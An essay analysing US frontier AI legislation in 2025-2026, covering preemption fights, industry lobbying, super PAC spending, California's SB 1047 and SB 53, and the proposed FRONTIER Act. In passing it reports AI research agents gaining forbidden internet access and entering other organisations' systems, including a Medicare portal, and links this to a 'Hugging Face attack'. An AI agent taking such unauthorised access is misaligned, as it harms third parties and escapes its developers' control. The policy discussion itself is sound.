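Sunset clauses can also end useful rules by accident. The American terrorism insurance programme lapsed at the end of 2014 because Congress had not finished renewing it, and resumed when a new law took effect on 12 January 2015. An AI law could reduce this danger by letting restrictions on models expire while reporting duties continue, so that legislators who miss the deadline still receive the information they need to decide on renewal.

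## Getting rules passed against industry opposition and official reluctance

The U.S. Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the leading bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the House in July. It was still in committee in early December. Several states have moved faster, so much of the fight is about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Floor preemption leaves stricter state laws in force, while ceiling preemption does not.

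### Four arguments against new rules

Many opponents think it is too early to regulate because rules written for today's models soon go out of date. This is a good argument against detailed technical requirements but a weaker one against reporting duties, which help a government learn what later rules should contain. In 1998, on similar grounds, Congress stopped the CFTC from asking about derivatives, and officials had less evidence when they later needed it.

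Opponents also say that rules slow innovation. In November 2025 President Trump complained of "overregulation by the States" and credited AI investment with strengthening the economy, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). If AI speeds up medicine and science, even a short delay forgoes large benefits. Small companies find compliance hardest, but they don't train frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The argument is stronger against state laws on the use of AI, which can affect any employer or shop.

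A third argument is that regulation would hand the lead to China. American developers may be only months ahead, and a government that falls behind loses influence over how anyone uses the technology. This is a serious objection to mandatory delays, because a 90-day wait before using a new model could use up half of a six-month lead. Incident reports would barely shorten the lead, and requiring developers to protect model weights from theft helps to preserve it. The administration has also applied the argument inconsistently. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then (Lau and colleagues).

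Finally, companies warn of a patchwork of state laws. At a conference on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, gave the example of online safety laws that require age checks but restrict the personal data a company needs to carry them out. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports two replies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said that states can test different approaches for Congress to build on. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

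Schruers is right that contradictory laws are a problem, but his example is not about frontier models. New York copied most of its incident definitions from California, so a frontier developer faces different deadlines rather than contradictory duties. The FRONTIER Act would not solve the problem he describes, because it expressly lets states keep their own rules on age verification.

### The $600 billion estimate

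In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, supported the argument against a patchwork of state AI laws with an estimate that preempting them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects from faster AI adoption by companies. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

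Federal taxes take roughly 17% of American output, so $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion of additional output over the decade, or nearly 1% of the total. For the estimate to be right, state laws would have to reduce output by that much. If they slowed adoption only a tenth as much as CCIA assumes, and revenue fell in proportion, the total saving would be about $95 billion.

The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131. Few of those laws concern frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would preempt only three kinds of duty, so its supporters can't credit it with the $600 billion. The estimate also includes money the government would gain but doesn't subtract the harm that the state laws might have prevented.

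### Campaign money in 2025 and 2026

In federal lobbying reports for 2025, Meta disclosed spending about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These sums cover every issue the companies lobbied on. Reports for the last quarter of 2026 are due in January 2027.

More of the new money went to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, started in August 2025. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the group borrowed its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, which had built a large fund to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. Public First supports stricter rules. The results below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm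 Fight* (NDTV Profit).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Andreessen Horowitz's founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and others |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

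These totals may be incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog considers a breach of disclosure rules. Its non-profit arm can also run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of the candidates it backed were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores, so the race is poor evidence that the larger budget wins. The victory also cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman dropped after protests from OpenAI employees.

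Both networks then mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in federal records that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group called Building the Future spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, which is consistent with Leading the Future's 41 winners only if Stan's count leaves out safe seats.

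Campaign spending doesn't reliably win a politician's agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

The money may be more useful for stopping laws. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which means that 41 senators can block it. Donors who oppose regulation therefore need fewer senators on their side than donors who want it.

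### Why officials hold back

Officials may delay or oppose a rule because they think it is wrong, lack the expertise to write it, fear blame for the result, or want to protect their own authority. Supporters of the rule need to know which reason applies, because an expert report can help an official who is unsure but won't persuade one who disagrees.

The White House seems to oppose state AI laws out of conviction, at least about who should decide. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state laws and opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly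 (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026).

The White House also intervened in Utah, where Fiefia had written a bill requiring safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's Republican leader, and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The letter may have helped to stop the bill, but Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

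The administration ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June, so it does not oppose all intervention. The two actions make more sense together if the White House wants to keep its freedom to act and dislikes fixed duties written by someone else.

EPIC argues that neither a president nor the FTC can preempt state law without Congress. No court has settled the administration's claims, but a lawsuit can have an effect before any ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. Governor Jared Polis had disliked parts of the original law from the start, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason.

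Lack of expertise is unlikely to explain Britain's delay in regulating frontier AI. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and the government runs one of the world's most capable AI testing institutes. Yet the government's September 2026 AI policy update listed no bill on frontier AI. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration.

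The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Officials said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, though businesses had also lobbied for more time. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, so the postponement is weak evidence about Europe's willingness to regulate frontier developers.

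Congressional committees compete for control of AI legislation. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they divided it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists two committees for the FRONTIER Act alone. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. These leaders may slow AI legislation even if they support it.

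Fear of blame is harder to observe because few officials admit to it. It can also push them toward regulation. In a syndicated article carried by NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, says he expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's spending.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California shows how a rule can pass after an official has rejected a stronger one. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

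Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener began again in early 2025 with a modest bill, SB 53, about whistleblowers and public computing power. After the experts published their report in June, he added the transparency and reporting duties they recommended.

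| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Dropped |
| Release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

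SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserved most duties for companies with high revenue, so it didn't meet Newsom's objection about small models. He signed it anyway in September 2025. Perhaps he accepted narrow coverage once the duties were lighter. The experts' report also let him sign a bill based on advice he had requested, which is easier than admitting that the veto was a mistake.

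Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. After the Hugging Face attack, however, the company wanted California to go further. SB 53 gave Illinois and New York a law to build on, and Illinois restored the outside audits that it had left out.

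In mid-2025 congressional Republicans added a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, and Wiener announced his expanded version of SB 53 eight days later.

The vote is weaker evidence against preemption than it looks. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz, its main supporter, before she abandoned the deal and moved to delete the moratorium. Cruz also voted to remove it once it was clear that it would fail. By March 2026 Blackburn was leading a bill that combined preemption with protections for children and creators. Many senators apparently objected to removing state laws without replacing them. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*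 (2026)).

### What the summer and the election changed

In a survey early in 2026, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

The Hugging Face attack gave supporters of the FRONTIER Act a good example, but it did not prompt the bill. Obernolte and Trahan had released their first draft on 4 June, and they introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. In a statement published by Trahan's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the breakout as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

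The November elections gave Democrats control of the bill. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's original AI law, both won seats in the House. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined two issues, so some of these voters may have been angry about electricity prices and had no opinion on incident reports.

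Sixteen days after the election, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption. The July version had ceiling preemption, and its drafters already knew about the attack, so the election is a more likely reason for the change than the attack. The incidents probably had more influence on the revision's expansion of incident reporting.

A Democratic Congress would still need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes to pass the bill. Overriding a Trump veto would take 31 more votes than the Democrats' 259 in the House and 11 more than their 56 in the Senate. All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends in January, so Trahan will have to introduce hers again. None of the three speakers at the December conference expected a comprehensive law within a year.

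### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July text sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model at release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
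| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Assessment by a licensed independent organisation at least every six months |

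A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license these organisations, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. They would send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. But the developer would still choose its assessor. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 10% chance of causing $5 billion in damage could easily pass if its expected benefits were $10 billion.

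The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new written finding. The government could not use any other law to restrict a model because of such a risk. This limit wouldn't necessarily prevent another order like the one against Anthropic, since Commerce based that one on foreign military intelligence.

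The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is much broader than California's, and includes "loss of control" of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt. If OpenAI's research model was large enough to count as a frontier model, the company would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by 23 July, 72 hours after it made the connection. If the agents' forbidden internet access in May also counted as loss of control, the report would have been due around 29 May, six weeks before the attack. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have disputed the earlier date. Congress should define the term in the bill.

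Another flaw is that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training lets developers train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

### One state law under a ceiling and a floor

The July version of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The June draft would have preempted a wider range of state laws, but only for three years, while the July clause has no expiry date. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First, said the June draft would turn the floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling"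 (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

Suppose California passed a stricter law based partly on OpenAI's proposal. Developers would have to monitor their agents during training and testing, and report within 24 hours whenever an agent entered another organisation's systems without permission, even if it did no harm.

| California duty | July text (ceiling) | November summary (floor) |
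|---|---|---|
| Monitor agents | Probably survives, because it is outside the three areas | Survives |
| Report any unauthorised entry within 24 hours | Blocked | Survives |
| SB 53's existing 15-day deadline | Blocked | Gives way to the stricter 72-hour deadline |

Under the ceiling, California could make a developer look for intrusions but couldn't make it report what it found. OpenAI had documented the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August, so under the floor it would have had to report the breach to California by 13 August. Under the ceiling, only the federal definition would apply, and OpenAI could argue that an agent doing its assigned research was never out of control.

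Under a federal floor, someone also has to decide which law is stricter. If California required reports within 24 hours but only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, its law would be tougher on deadlines but weaker on coverage. Congress could avoid this dispute by having courts compare the laws one duty at a time. Trahan has not released the full text, and according to Lau and colleagues, Jay Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. His office presented the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws, but the new version would allow one.

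### Judging industry support

A company's support for a bill is informative only if one knows which duties the bill would remove as well as which it would add. SB 53 removed no existing duties, so Anthropic's endorsement was a fairly good sign, although the law required little new from a company that already published a safety framework. Anthropic's leaked federal draft would have let the government block dangerous models, but it would also have preempted state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, as Ramzanali and Lenhart point out.

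The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give most large developers more duties than they have now, but they would benefit mainly from the future state laws it would block. A legislator who compared the bill only with existing law would miss this benefit.

A company that supported the bill's July text but opposes the November version should explain whether it objects to the additional federal duties or to letting stricter state laws stand. The second objection isn't necessarily cynical, since a single standard does save money. The company could show good faith by naming the strictest state rule it would accept as the national standard.

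Support for strict rules can also be self-interested. Anthropic helps fund Public First, and a large developer can afford audits more easily than a new rival can. Legislators should judge the rules on their merits and treat either side's position as weak evidence.
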